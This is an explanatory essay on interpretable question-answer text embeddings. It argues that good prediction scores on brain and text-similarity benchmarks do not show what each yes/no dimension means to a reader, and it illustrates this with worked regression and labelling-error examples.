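# Why accurate question-answer embeddings can still be misread: prediction scores and the meaning of each dimension

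## Question-answer embeddings and what it means to read one

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. Programs that search, sort or compare documents treat two texts as similar when their vectors are close together. Most embeddings come from neural networks, and nobody can say what a single number in one of them stands for. This matters little in a search engine, but more in medicine and law, where somebody may have to justify a decision, and in neuroscience, where researchers fit models to brain recordings to learn what the brain responds to.

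A question-answer embedding represents a text with answers to yes/no questions instead of unexplained numbers. A language model, called the *answerer*, answers a fixed list of questions about each text, and its answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no, make up the vector. Each entry is one dimension, labeled with its question. A *reader* is a person who uses the wording of a question to say what its dimension means.

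Take the sentence "On Sunday we had lunch at my mother's" and three questions:

- Does the input mention time?
- Does the input include dialogue?
- Does the input mention a specific location?

Sunday is a time, so the entry for time is 1. Nobody speaks, so the entry for dialogue is 0. If the answerer counts "at my mother's" as a specific location, the vector is [1, 0, 1]; if not, it is [1, 0, 0]. Repeating this for a collection of texts gives a table with one row per text and one answer column per question.

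*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. The text is "Apple is a technology company", and the questions are whether the article is about AI, about sports and about food. The paper gives the embedding as [1, 0, 0], although the sentence does not mention AI and a strict reader would answer no to all three questions.

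### How QA-Emb works

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as QA-Emb and applied it mainly to brain activity. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner recorded activity in about 100,000 small blocks of tissue, or voxels, per person. An encoding model predicts such responses from features of what a person hears or sees.

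Benara and colleagues used six prompts to generate 674 questions with GPT-4. In some prompts, they asked for varied questions that would classify sentences from a first-person story. In one, they told the model to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and in another they included sentences from the actual stories.

Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered the questions at each word of each story. Their input was only the ten preceding words, often a sentence fragment, even though many of the questions begin "Does the sentence". The researchers averaged the answers across both models and two prompts, so a value can fall between 0 and 1 where the answers conflict.

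An elastic net shortened the list of questions. This form of regression has a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful or redundant questions to exactly zero, and the questions with nonzero weights stay in the embedding. One setting left 29 questions, which outperformed an older interpretable feature set with 985 entries.

The last step is ridge regression. Like any linear regression, it predicts its target as a weighted sum. Each question has a weight, and the prediction adds up the weights of the questions answered yes. If the weights are 0.4 for time, −0.2 for dialogue and 0.3 for location, the vector [1, 0, 1] gives a prediction of 0.7, and [1, 0, 0] gives 0.4. Ordinary regression picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data. With hundreds of overlapping questions, it can give two near-duplicates huge weights of opposite sign that cancel out on the training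 data but predict poorly on new data. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights.

For a single voxel, and in simplified form, the whole task is to choose the questions Q and the weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · v_Q(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th snippet of text and yᵢ is the brain response to it. Q is the list of questions, v_Q(xᵢ) is the vector of answers to them, and θ holds one weight per question, so θ · v_Q(xᵢ) is the weighted sum of the answers. The sum Σᵢ runs over all snippets in the training data. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ, which is zero or greater, sets how strongly large weights are penalised. Benara and colleagues print the formula without the squares, but the squared version is standard. They chose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the training data, scoring it on the rest, and keeping the best of 12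 values between 10 and 10,000. Nobody can search every possible list of questions, so they used prompting and the elastic net to choose Q instead of minimising over it exactly.

The researchers also interpolated the answers to match the scanner's timing and added time-delayed copies because blood flow lags behind the words. A weight for "specific location" therefore applies to a smoothed, delayed series of answers about ten-word fragments.

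Most readers would take two of the 29 questions to be the same. One asks "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and the other replaces "mention" with "reference". Their importance scores, relative to 1 for the top question, are 0.547 and 0.545. Ridge regression gives identical columns identical weights, so the small gap implies that the answerer answered the two wordings differently for at least some snippets.

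### Predictive fidelity

Predictive fidelity is how well a model built on the embedding predicts its target on data that played no part in the fitting. The usual measure depends on the target:

- For brain data it is the test correlation, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new stories, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none.
- For text similarity it is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the embedding ranks pairs of texts by similarity with how people rank them.

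### One wording, three things

A phrase such as "mentions a specific location" can refer to the question as written, the answerer's rule, or the reader's rule. The answerer's rule is whatever in effect sorts texts into yes and no when the system runs. The reader's rule is how a reader would sort the same texts by answering the question. Each rule assigns an answer to every text, which the wording alone does not do.

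The rule for answering a question can change while the question's wording stays the same. Asking a large model thousands of questions about millions of texts is expensive, so many systems use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the large model's answers. Sun and colleagues put the price of 10,000 questions on 8.8 million articles at $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and at $41 with their distilled model. A distilled model like this produces a probability of yes, which a cut-off turns into an answer. If "at my mother's" gets a probability of 0.4, it counts as a specific location with a cut-off of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* that a very low cut-off may widen the gap between the model's standard and a human's, with the model answering yes where a person would say no.

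One recent system sets its values by a rule even further from the wording of the questions. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes medical embeddings with "self-describing" dimensions. The variant that needs no training turns the text and all 8,855 questions into ordinary neural vectors, then enters a 1 for the 256 questions it selects as closest to the text, with an optional adjustment for variety. No model answers the questions, and every text gets 256 ones, however many questions deserve a yes. In one example, a patient has a history of lung cancer and chest pain, and a scan reveals spreading cancer but no blocked coronary artery. Among the top-rated dimensions is the question whether there is evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart valves or heart tissue. Nothing in the text suggests such an infection, but the question scores highly because the rule measures closeness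 to the text, and the two are close in topic.

A reader who checks a few examples may miss such a difference, because two rules can agree on every familiar case and disagree on a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry illustrates this with John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" might mean "same body" or "same memories", and everything people have said about persons fits both meanings, because body and memories always go together in ordinary life.

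### Borderline cases, vagueness and ambiguity

A borderline case is a text for which competent speakers who know all the facts may reasonably answer either yes or no. For example, "at my mother's" is a borderline case for the question of whether a text mentions a specific location. The definition requires knowing all the facts in order to exclude doubt that comes from ignorance. Someone who reads "we loved the Blue Lion" and does not know whether it is a pub or a comic strip can look it up. Learning the mother's street and house number would not resolve the doubt about "at my mother's", because that doubt is about what counts as mentioning a specific location.

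Such cases arise from vagueness when a word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Among "at 12 Mill Lane", "in Vienna", "in Austria", "in Europe" and "abroad", the street address is clearly a specific location and "abroad" clearly is not, but there is no correct point in between to stop saying yes. Égré (2026) points out in *Vagueness* that speakers must also settle which features count and how to weigh them. For a specific location, size and having a name could both count, and they can conflict. "In Europe" names a place but covers a continent, while "at my mother's" picks out one house without naming it.

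An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "I miss Georgia" mentions a specific location if Georgia is the country or the US state, but not if Georgia is a friend. The speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which she meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from a lack of detail. "My aunt" has only one meaning, though it doesn't specify whether she is a mother's or a father's sister. Similarly, "at my mother's" doesn't specify the town.

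Égré classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, arguing that a vague word has many precise interpretations, all close to one another. Separating the two is more useful here because they need different fixes. A speaker can remove an ambiguity by choosing a meaning, but has to announce a new boundary to remove vagueness. Merely intending "child" to mean anyone under eighteen does not make it literally mean that. Both problems can occur in the same question. "Specific" may mean "particular" or "precisely stated", and the mother's house is a particular place that the sentence does not precisely state.

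Égré quotes the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 called questions about whether some grains make a heap "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". A question-answer embedding requires a yes or no answer, so a borderline text recorded as a 1 looks exactly like a clear case.

### Reading agreement

Reading agreement is the share of texts on which a reader and the answerer give the same answer to a question. It should be measured both on all texts and on borderline cases alone. The example below uses invented answers to the question "Does the input mention a specific location?", and its last three texts are borderline.

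| Text | Answerer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| we flew to Vienna | yes | yes | yes |
| he told me a joke | no | no | no |
| I was so tired | no | no | no |
| lunch at my mother's | yes | no | yes |
| she stood in the kitchen | yes | no | yes |
| somewhere up north | yes | no | no |

Ben agrees with the answerer on five of the six texts, including two of the three borderline ones. Anna agrees on three of the six, none of them borderline. In a real collection her overall agreement would probably be much higher, because most questions have a clear answer for most texts, usually no.

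Overall agreement can make a model look more accurate than it is, as the distilled model of Sun and colleagues shows, though this comparison is between two models and involves no reader. On texts kept out of training, the small model gave the same answer as GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. But only about 12% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were yes, so a program that always answered no would have scored 88%. When the small model answered yes, GPT-4o-mini had also answered yes in only 74% of cases. The training procedure probably explains much of this, because it gave errors on yes answers about 7.5 times the weight of errors on no answers, which favours a model that answers yes too often. A reader who understood every question exactly as GPT-4o-mini did would still be wrong about roughly a quarter of the yes answers in the embedding.

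### The inference under examination

Benara and colleagues write that their 29 questions "constitute a human-readable description of the entire model". Many users of these embeddings are likely to make the inference behind that remark, which is that if the model predicts well and its dimensions are plain questions, we know what each dimension means.

Reading each dimension by its question is attractive for good reasons. Researchers who explain a neural network usually find a feature and then guess at a description, whereas QA-Emb starts with the description and gives it to the answerer word for word. A good prediction score also looks like a check on the answers, since random answers would predict nothing. Some of the results also agree with earlier work. In the brain model, the weights for a question about physical settings picked out regions that earlier studies had linked to places.

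The usual measure of interpretability, cognitive load, does not test whether people interpret an embedding correctly. Sun and colleagues define it as the number of questions answered yes for both texts in a pair, and Oda and colleagues use the same count for text similarity. A lower count means there is less to read, but a reader can still misunderstand every question. Oda and colleagues also suggest that differing interpretations are less likely with sparse yes/no vectors, in which most entries are 0, than with dense ones, but they did not test this with readers.

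The inference can fail because the reader and the model apply different rules when answering a question. Sun and colleagues give the example of a study of cocoa and mental function in elderly people. Their model answers yes when asked whether the research aims to understand or treat neurological conditions, and they accept the answer because the study deals with cognitive function. A neurologist might well reject it, reasoning that ageing is not a neurological condition, and would then misread that dimension for similar texts.

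It can also fail because readers differ. Égré cites experiments in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person sometimes gave a different answer when asked again. A better answerer cannot fix this. If Anna and Ben disagree about what counts as a "specific location", a model that matches Anna on every text must disagree with Ben on some, and they can look at the same weight in the same brain model and report different findings.

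## Why a prediction score cannot settle what a dimension means

A prediction score is computed without anyone interpreting the dimensions, so it can support any interpretation of them only indirectly. How strong that support is depends on how a linear model uses the answers.

### The fit uses the answers and ignores the wording

The formula that Benara and colleagues minimise depends on the list of questions Q only through the answers, v_Q(xᵢ). Once the answerer has filled in the table, the regression works on columns of numbers and would give the same result if the columns had no names.

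Suppose a clerical error swaps the names of the location and dialogue columns. The regression still gives the location answers a weight of 0.3 and the dialogue answers a weight of −0.2, so the test correlation is unchanged. Anyone who looks up these two weights will find each under the wrong question, and the error can't be detected from the correlation.

Columns don't normally get their labels by accident, since the answerer had the question in its prompt and the wording shaped its answers. But a milder mix-up happens whenever the reader and the answerer apply different rules. An accurate label for the column might be "mentions a specific location, counting kitchens and relatives' houses". A reader who wouldn't count those will misread the column, and the prediction score is the same however the reader interprets the label.

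Choosing questions by how well they predict doesn't help establish what they measure. The elastic net also works from the columns alone, so it keeps a question if the answers improve the fit, however the answerer interpreted the wording. If an odd interpretation predicts better than the ordinary one, it makes the question more likely to be kept. Benara and colleagues mention two other ways to choose questions. A language model could write new ones about the texts with the largest prediction errors, which still selects for prediction. Or it could pick the relevant questions from a list, which takes the wording into account but doesn't check the answers.

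### Different rules for borderline cases, similar scores

Two rules that differ only on borderline cases produce similar columns, because most texts are not borderline. For example, if two such rules were used to answer "Does the input mention a specific location?" for 1,000 texts, they would agree on most of them.

| | Texts | Answerer says yes | Reader says yes | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
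| Clear yes | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Clear no | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Borderline | 150 | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 370 | 280 | 910 |

The answerer says yes to 120 of the 150 borderline texts, including all 30 to which the reader says yes. Both say no to another 30, so they agree on 60 of the 150, or 40%. Across all texts, they agree on 91%.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If the two answered independently, with their rates of yes and no unchanged, they would agree on 0.37 × 0.28 + 0.63 × 0.72, or about 56% of texts. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible, which here is (0.91 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557), or about 0.80. Many researchers would call that very good. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.81.

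Now suppose that the brain response depends only on the reader's rule. It has one average level for texts to which the reader says yes and another for the rest, plus noise unrelated to either column. The answerer's column then predicts the response only through its overlap with the reader's column, and the correlations multiply:

corr(response, answerer) = corr(response, reader) × corr(reader, answerer)

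If the reader's column correlates with the response at 0.12, the answerer's column correlates at 0.12 × 0.81, or about 0.10. These values are realistic for brain data, where the whole QA-Emb model had an average test correlation of 0.116.

A gap of 0.02 is hard to detect in a single voxel. The test stories of Benara and colleagues have 639 time points, so the standard error of one correlation is about 0.04 even if the time points are independent, and in brain data they rarely are. Averaging over thousands of voxels would make a small gap easier to detect, but measuring the gap requires both columns, including the reader's answers to every text. Anyone who has those answers can compare the two columns directly, without brain data.

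Even in the worst case, where the answerer said yes to all 150 borderline texts and the reader said no to all of them, they would still agree on 85% of texts and their columns would correlate at 0.71. The answerer's column would correlate with the response at 0.085.

The score also contains little information about where the disagreements are. If the same 9% of disagreements were scattered at random over all 1,000 texts, most of them would be plain mistakes about clear cases, but the two columns would still correlate at about 0.79 instead of 0.81. A researcher who saw only the score could not tell a careless answerer from a careful one with a different idea of what counts as a specific location.

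In a full model, the loss from one column is likely to be even smaller, because questions about settings, travel and buildings overlap with the question about locations, and the regression can shift weight to them.

### Remixed columns

Besides the prediction score, researchers usually look at the weights to learn what a brain region responds to, and the weights depend on how the columns divide up the information.

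Take a model with a weight of 0.4 for time (t) and 0.3 for location (l), and replace the two columns with their sum and their difference. Weights of 0.35 and 0.05 on the new columns give the same predictions as before:

0.35(t + l) + 0.05(t − l) = 0.4t + 0.3l

This works for any invertible remixing, meaning one that can be undone to recover the original columns. If a matrix A turns each answer vector v into Av, the new weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ give the old prediction θ · v for every text. Least squares without a penalty finds the best prediction among all weighted sums of the columns. Both sets of columns have the same weighted sums, so the resulting prediction is the same.

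A column's weight can even change sign while its answers stay the same. If we keep the time column t and replace l with m = l + 2t, then 0.4t + 0.3l = −0.2t + 0.3m. The weight on t goes from 0.4 to −0.2 because the other column changed.

Fewer remixings leave the predictions of ridge regression unchanged, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 for the original columns and 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.125 for the sum and difference. With the same λ, the penalty is smaller for the new version, so ridge regression gives different predictions. Dividing both new columns by √2 removes the difference. The weights become 0.495 and 0.071, and their squares again add up to 0.25. The remixing is now a rotation combined with a mirror flip, which changes the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. Ridge regression gives identical predictions after any rotation, with or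 without a flip.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, worked out what this means for brain research. A fit without a penalty tests only which response patterns the features can produce in combination, so any two sets of features that can produce the same patterns are indistinguishable. A ridge penalty amounts to an assumption that the weights are scattered around zero in a bell curve, which also makes some patterns more probable than others. Two sets of features that used to be indistinguishable may now predict differently, but every set still has infinitely many equivalents. In their notation, M holds the feature values and Ω describes the assumed spread of the weights. Two models are equivalent whenever

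M₁Ω₁M₁ᵀ = M₂Ω₂M₂ᵀ

Two equivalent models can produce very different maps of weights across the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, therefore warn against the "feature fallacy" of concluding from a model's success that the brain encodes that model's particular features. Nastase's *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (2026) raises the same point about a later brain model with 35 questions.

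The problem also arises when two sets of features are not exactly equivalent. *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* describes three simulations in which a model's features differed systematically from the simulated brain's but still predicted its responses accurately, because the two sets were correlated.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that a weight measures what a feature contributes alongside all the others, which can differ greatly from what it predicts alone. In their example, a voxel responds only to faces, but none of the model's features describe faces. Features unrelated to faces may still get large weights if together they pick out the contexts in which faces tend to appear. Conversely, an informative feature can get a weight of zero when another carries the same information, especially under a penalty that favours using fewer features. The elastic net has such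 a penalty, so a question's absence from the 29 questions doesn't show that the brain ignores its topic. Kriegeskorte and Douglas offer the simple remedy of interpreting only a model's accuracy, preferably in comparison with other models, rather than its weights, but this would remove much of the reason for using a question-answer embedding.

### How a different rule changes a weight

Remixing changes the weights even when everyone agrees on the answers. Disagreement about borderline cases also changes the weights, and we can use the 1,000 texts to see by how much. In a regression with one yes/no column and an intercept, the weight is the average response to the yes texts minus the average response to the no texts.

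Let the average response be 1 for clear yes texts and 0 for clear no texts. The response to borderline texts could be anything. The table gives the weight under each rule for three possible borderline responses.

| Average response to borderline texts | Weight, answerer's rule | Weight, reader's rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

In the top row, the answerer's yes group has 250 texts with an average response of 1 and 120 with an average of −1, so its mean is 130/370, or 0.35. The no group has 600 texts at 0 and 30 at −1, so its mean is −0.05. The difference is 0.40. Under the reader's rule, the yes group includes only 30 of the borderline texts, and the difference is 0.95. A reader who interprets the 0.40 by her own rule will think that mentioning a specific location matters less than half as much as it does under that rule. In the bottom row,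 she would slightly overestimate how much it matters.

In the top row, the reader's column would also predict better, with a correlation about 2.2 times as high as the answerer's. Comparing the two columns would reveal the difference, but researchers normally have only the answerer's column, and they can't tell from a correlation of 0.12 that another rule would have reached 0.27.

In *Large Language Models*, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) distinguish two uses of a language model on text. Researchers who only want to forecast an outcome need forecasts that stay accurate on data outside the model's training data. Researchers who want to estimate how a concept relates to an outcome need labels that match their own measurement of the concept, which the paper defines as the labels they would produce with unlimited time and money. Interpreting a dimension's weight is the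 second kind of task, and the reader's rule is the measurement that the labels need to match.

When the label is a predictor, as in a question-answer embedding, their result is

α = λα* + c

α* is the weight under the ideal labels, and α is the weight under the model's labels. λ is the slope from regressing the ideal labels on the model's labels, and c is the slope from regressing the part of the outcome that the ideal labels don't explain on the model's labels. In the example, the reader says yes to 280 of the answerer's 370 yes texts and to none of its no texts, so λ is 280/370, or 0.76. That alone would shrink the weight from 0.95 to 0.72. The remaining drop of 0.32 is c, which arises because the 90 texts on which the two disagree have unusually low responses, even compared with other texts to which the reader says no.

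Shrinking alone would be fairly harmless, since it makes effects look weaker without changing their direction. The c term can raise or lower a weight, and its size depends on which texts the two rules treat differently. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which texts those are. Ludwig and colleagues prove that researchers can safely use a model's labels unchecked in every possible study only if the labels match the ideal ones everywhere.

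### Evidence that labelling errors change conclusions

Many studies, mostly in the social sciences, have measured the damage that differences between labels cause. They treat one set of labels as correct and every departure from it as an error, whereas here neither answer to a borderline text is wrong. The same arithmetic still applies, because it requires only two columns of labels that differ.

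The closest parallels are studies that use the labels as predictors. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) used Perspective, a widely used automatic classifier, to rate 448,000 news-site comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it too often labelled comments toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The researchers then used a comment's toxicity and number of likes to model whether it disclosed such an identity. They found a direct relationship between likes and disclosure when they used the human ratings, but no clear sign of one when they used Perspective's.

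TeBlunthuis and colleagues also point out that errors don't always weaken an effect, contrary to a common belief. Random errors do weaken it in a linear regression with a single predictor. With several predictors, even random errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can bias it in any direction. A brain model with 29 or 674 questions has several predictors, and a consistent rule for borderline cases produces systematic differences in the answers.

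*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under the paper's assumptions, the confidence interval around a weight has the right width but the wrong centre, so a biased result looks as precise as a sound one. The researchers tested this on job advertisements that a language model, trained on thousands of human labels, had sorted by whether they offered remote work. Although the classifier was highly accurate, most of the uncorrected estimates of the link between remote work and wages by occupation fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

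Changing the model that answers the questions can have a similar effect. Ludwig and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, whether financial headlines from 2019 were good, bad or neutral news for the company, using nine prompts for each model. They related the labels to the company's share returns over the next one, five and ten days. The weights on the labels differed in size and sometimes in sign across models and prompts, even though the headlines and returns were the same.

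Two larger studies use the labels as the outcome instead. The bias then has a simpler form, the slope from regressing the labelling errors on the explanatory variables. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression with 90% accurate labels. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, rather than the intended 95%.

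They also used 18 real datasets. One was a collection of bills from the US Congress, and for the other 17 the task was to estimate how common each category was. In the misinformation dataset, the language model Flan-UL2 labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but the share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by nine percentage points, and the 95% interval contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. The researchers' method has experts label a random sample of texts, then corrects the estimate using the differences between their labels and the model's. With 100 expert labels, the interval contained the true share in 96.2% of trials.

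A correction like this uses someone's labels as the standard, so the corrected figure reflects the rule of whoever labels the sample, whether Anna or Ben. Egami and colleagues designed their method for outcomes, so it would also need adapting to work on the dimensions of an embedding.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted wrong conclusions on a much larger scale. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if only one of the two sets, human or model, showed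 a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, against 62.5% for conclusions drawn at random. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where there was none, and missed 32% of the real ones. When it found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

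Accurate labels only partly protected against wrong conclusions. The F1 score measures accuracy by combining missed cases and false alarms. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A regression explained about 15% of the variation in errors, and the F1 score accounted for less than 8% of that explained variation.

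Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the estimate has hardly changed. Errors were most common near this 0.05 threshold. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

The results may be too optimistic for borderline cases, however. When several people had labelled a text and disagreed, Baumann and colleagues dropped it, which would remove many borderline texts. The errors they counted therefore come mostly from texts with an agreed answer. They also found no relation between human agreement on a task and the error rate, but for the same reason this is little evidence about texts on which people differ.

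### What good prediction does support

One fair objection to the remixing argument is that remixed columns no longer answer questions. The time and location columns can sum to 2 or differ by −1, and neither number answers a yes/no question. The embedding's designers also fix the columns in advance by asking questions, and nobody rotates them afterwards. Remixing therefore casts doubt on the claim that a brain region represents locations, but not on the claim that a column records which texts mention a location.

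This is a good reply, but some remixings do produce real questions. Suppose a model gives "Does the text mention a place?" a weight of 0.3 and "Does the text mention a place abroad?" a weight of 0.2. If we replace the first question with "Does the text mention a place, but none abroad?", least squares gives the new question 0.3 and the question about places abroad 0.5, and all predictions stay the same. Nobody has misunderstood a question, and every answer may be correct. The weight for "abroad" was 0.2 when it measured the difference between foreign places and other places, and it is 0.5 now that it measures the difference between foreign places and no place at all. A reader who ignores the other questions in the list will misreport one of these two weights.

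The defender can also point to where in the brain a column predicts well. For example, the column for the question about physical settings predicts well in the brain's place regions. The regression did not use the question's wording, so this match is independent evidence for the label. It would also expose a gross labelling error. If someone had swapped the names of the location and dialogue columns, the column labelled "dialogue" would predict activity in the place regions, and a neuroscientist would notice.

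A prediction score can be strong evidence that a column is related to a voxel's response but weak evidence about which rule produced the column's answers. As a rough example, suppose a voxel in a place region correlates with the location column at 0.12 over 639 test points, and treat the points as independent. That result is about 100 times as likely if the true correlation is 0.12 as it is if the column is unrelated to the response. But it is less than 1.2 times as likely if the true correlation is 0.12 as if it is 0.098, the value for an answerer that disagrees with the reader on most borderline texts. Real time points are not independent, which brings both ratios closer to one. Data from more voxels would help distinguish the two values only if researchers knew beforehand that the reader's rule should give exactly 0.12, which they don't.

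A good score in the expected region is evidence that the answerer mostly gets clear cases right. It doesn't show that the answer for any individual text is right, since a column with some random mistakes would score almost as well. It doesn't single out one wording of the question either, since a column for "describes a scene" might do equally well in the place regions, and a dimension can carry information that its name does not mention. The evidence is also limited to texts like those in the test set, since rules that agree there may give different answers on other texts.

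The score offers almost no guidance on borderline cases. A researcher could do better by testing the borderline texts separately, to see whether the brain responds to those the answerer marked yes as it does to texts where yes is clearly right. Even a perfect match would show only how the brain and the answerer treat these texts. If a region responds to "lunch at my mother's" exactly as it does to "we flew to Vienna", Anna can accept the finding and still deny that the first phrase mentions a specific location.

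## Benchmark results: scores that hold while the answers change

In the papers that introduced question-answer embeddings, researchers replaced one part of a system, such as the answerer or the list of questions, and measured the score again to see whether the part was worth the resources it used. When a replacement changes the answers but not the wording of the questions, the result also shows how much the score depends on what each dimension records.

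### QA-Emb with different answerers

Benara and colleagues found that QA-Emb had an average test correlation of 0.116. This was 26% higher than that of Eng1000, the older interpretable feature set, whose entries record how often a word appears near other words. It was also 5% higher than that of BERT, a 2018 language model with unlabelled dimensions, but 7% lower than that of the best model from Meta's LLaMA family. The result for 29 questions comes from only one of the three participants. For that person, the correlation was 0.122 with the 29 questions, 0.118 with Eng1000, and 0.141 with all 674 questions.

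It made little difference which model answered the questions. With the same 674 questions, LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.112 on its own, or 0.114 when the prompt included worked examples. Mistral-7B scored 0.105, and averaging the answers gave 0.116. Scores varied far more between participants, from 0.084 to 0.141.

The distillation experiment shows how often the answerers disagreed, which these figures don't. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to reproduce LLaMA-3's answers to all 674 questions at once, using about 123,000 ten-word fragments from the training stories. On the test stories, its answers matched LLaMA-3's 88.5% of the time, so about 78 of the 674 answers differed for an average fragment.

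| Participant | Original answers | Distilled, yes/no | Distilled, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Average | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.113 |

More than a tenth of the answers changed, but the average score fell by only 0.003, or 0.001 when the researchers used the small model's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers. For two of the three participants, one of the distilled versions scored higher than the original.

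The 88.5% figure may also understate how much the columns changed. If only 12% of the answers were yes, as in Sun and colleagues' data, an 11.5% mismatch could affect a large share of the yes answers.

### Why the errors average out

Benara and colleagues explain the small loss by pointing out that each prediction uses many questions and many fragments, so a single wrong answer has little effect. The two test stories contain 4,594 fragments and 639 time points, or about seven fragments per time point. Suppose that 11.5% of answers are wrong, with as many false yeses as false noes. The typical error in one answer, measured as the root mean square, is then √0.115, or 0.34. For the average of n answers, it is

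√(0.115 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of the fragments. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the average of seven answers has a typical error of only 0.13. The regression then adds up hundreds of questions, and some of their remaining errors cancel out too.

If the same error occurs in all seven fragments, ρ is 1 and the typical error stays at 0.34. Using a different rule for borderline cases has roughly this effect. As the ten-word window moves through a story, eight fragments in a row contain the whole phrase "at my mother's". An answerer that counts the phrase as a specific location will probably answer yes for all eight, so averaging them still gives yes.

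Averaging therefore explains only why careless mistakes do little harm. A different rule would do little harm because, as noted earlier, borderline texts are a minority and overlapping columns can make up for much of the loss. Either kind of disagreement could produce both the 0.003 drop and the 88.5% match rate.

Averaging also doesn't help someone who looks up a single answer about a single text, as people would when using these embeddings to explain why two documents are similar.

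### How CQG-MBQA makes and answers its questions

Sun and colleagues designed their system, CQG-MBQA, to compare documents in general. They wanted questions that separate similar texts, because asking a language model for questions about sample texts tends to produce generic ones. In their example, "Is it a mammal?" doesn't separate whales and dolphins from giraffes, but a question about navigating by echolocation does.

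The procedure has four steps:

1. An existing neural embedding called AnglE converts 6.8 million texts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 5,000 groups.
2. For each group, GPT-4o-mini sees six texts from the group, 18 from neighbouring groups and 18 from elsewhere. It writes ten questions that should get a yes for all six texts and a no for the other 36.
3. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for ten new texts, five from inside the group and five from outside. The question's quality is the share of yeses inside minus the share outside.
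4. The researchers keep up to four of the best questions per group and remove near-duplicates, which leaves 9,614.

A question with five yeses inside the group and one outside has a quality of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This score measures how well the answers separate the group from other texts, but nobody checks whether the answers are correct. Three of the five outside texts come from neighbouring groups, where borderline cases are likely, and every yes there lowers the question's quality. The procedure therefore favours questions for which GPT-4o-mini answers yes for texts in the group and no for texts just outside it, whether or not a reader would agree.

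The distilled answerer then uses AnglE to turn a text into 1,024 numbers, and a tiny network for each question turns those into a probability of yes. The network does not receive the question's wording, which influences the answer only through the labels that GPT-4o-mini gave to about 1,000 sample texts, half of them from the group that inspired the question. The 96% match with GPT-4o-mini was measured on held-out texts sampled in the same way.

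CQG-MBQA scored 77.60 on text similarity, measured as Spearman's rank correlation multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven datasets. AnglE itself scored 85.93. The researchers also adapted QA-Emb's way of writing questions and distilled the answers in the same way as for CQG-MBQA. This version scored 65.20, so the choice of questions affects the score.

In other experiments, leaving out the quality check in step 3 lowered the score by 1.6 points, while replacing AnglE with either of two other well-regarded encoders lowered it by 5.4 or 7.2 points. The similarity score seems to depend more on the choice of encoder than on checking that the questions get the intended answers.

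### Other contents, similar or higher scores

Several experiments went further and replaced or removed much of what the dimensions contain.

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 7,693 of 10,654 questions (Sun and colleagues) | Similarity | 65.20 | 65.07 |
| Use a differently built list of questions (Oda and colleagues) | Similarity | 79.28 | 79.27 |
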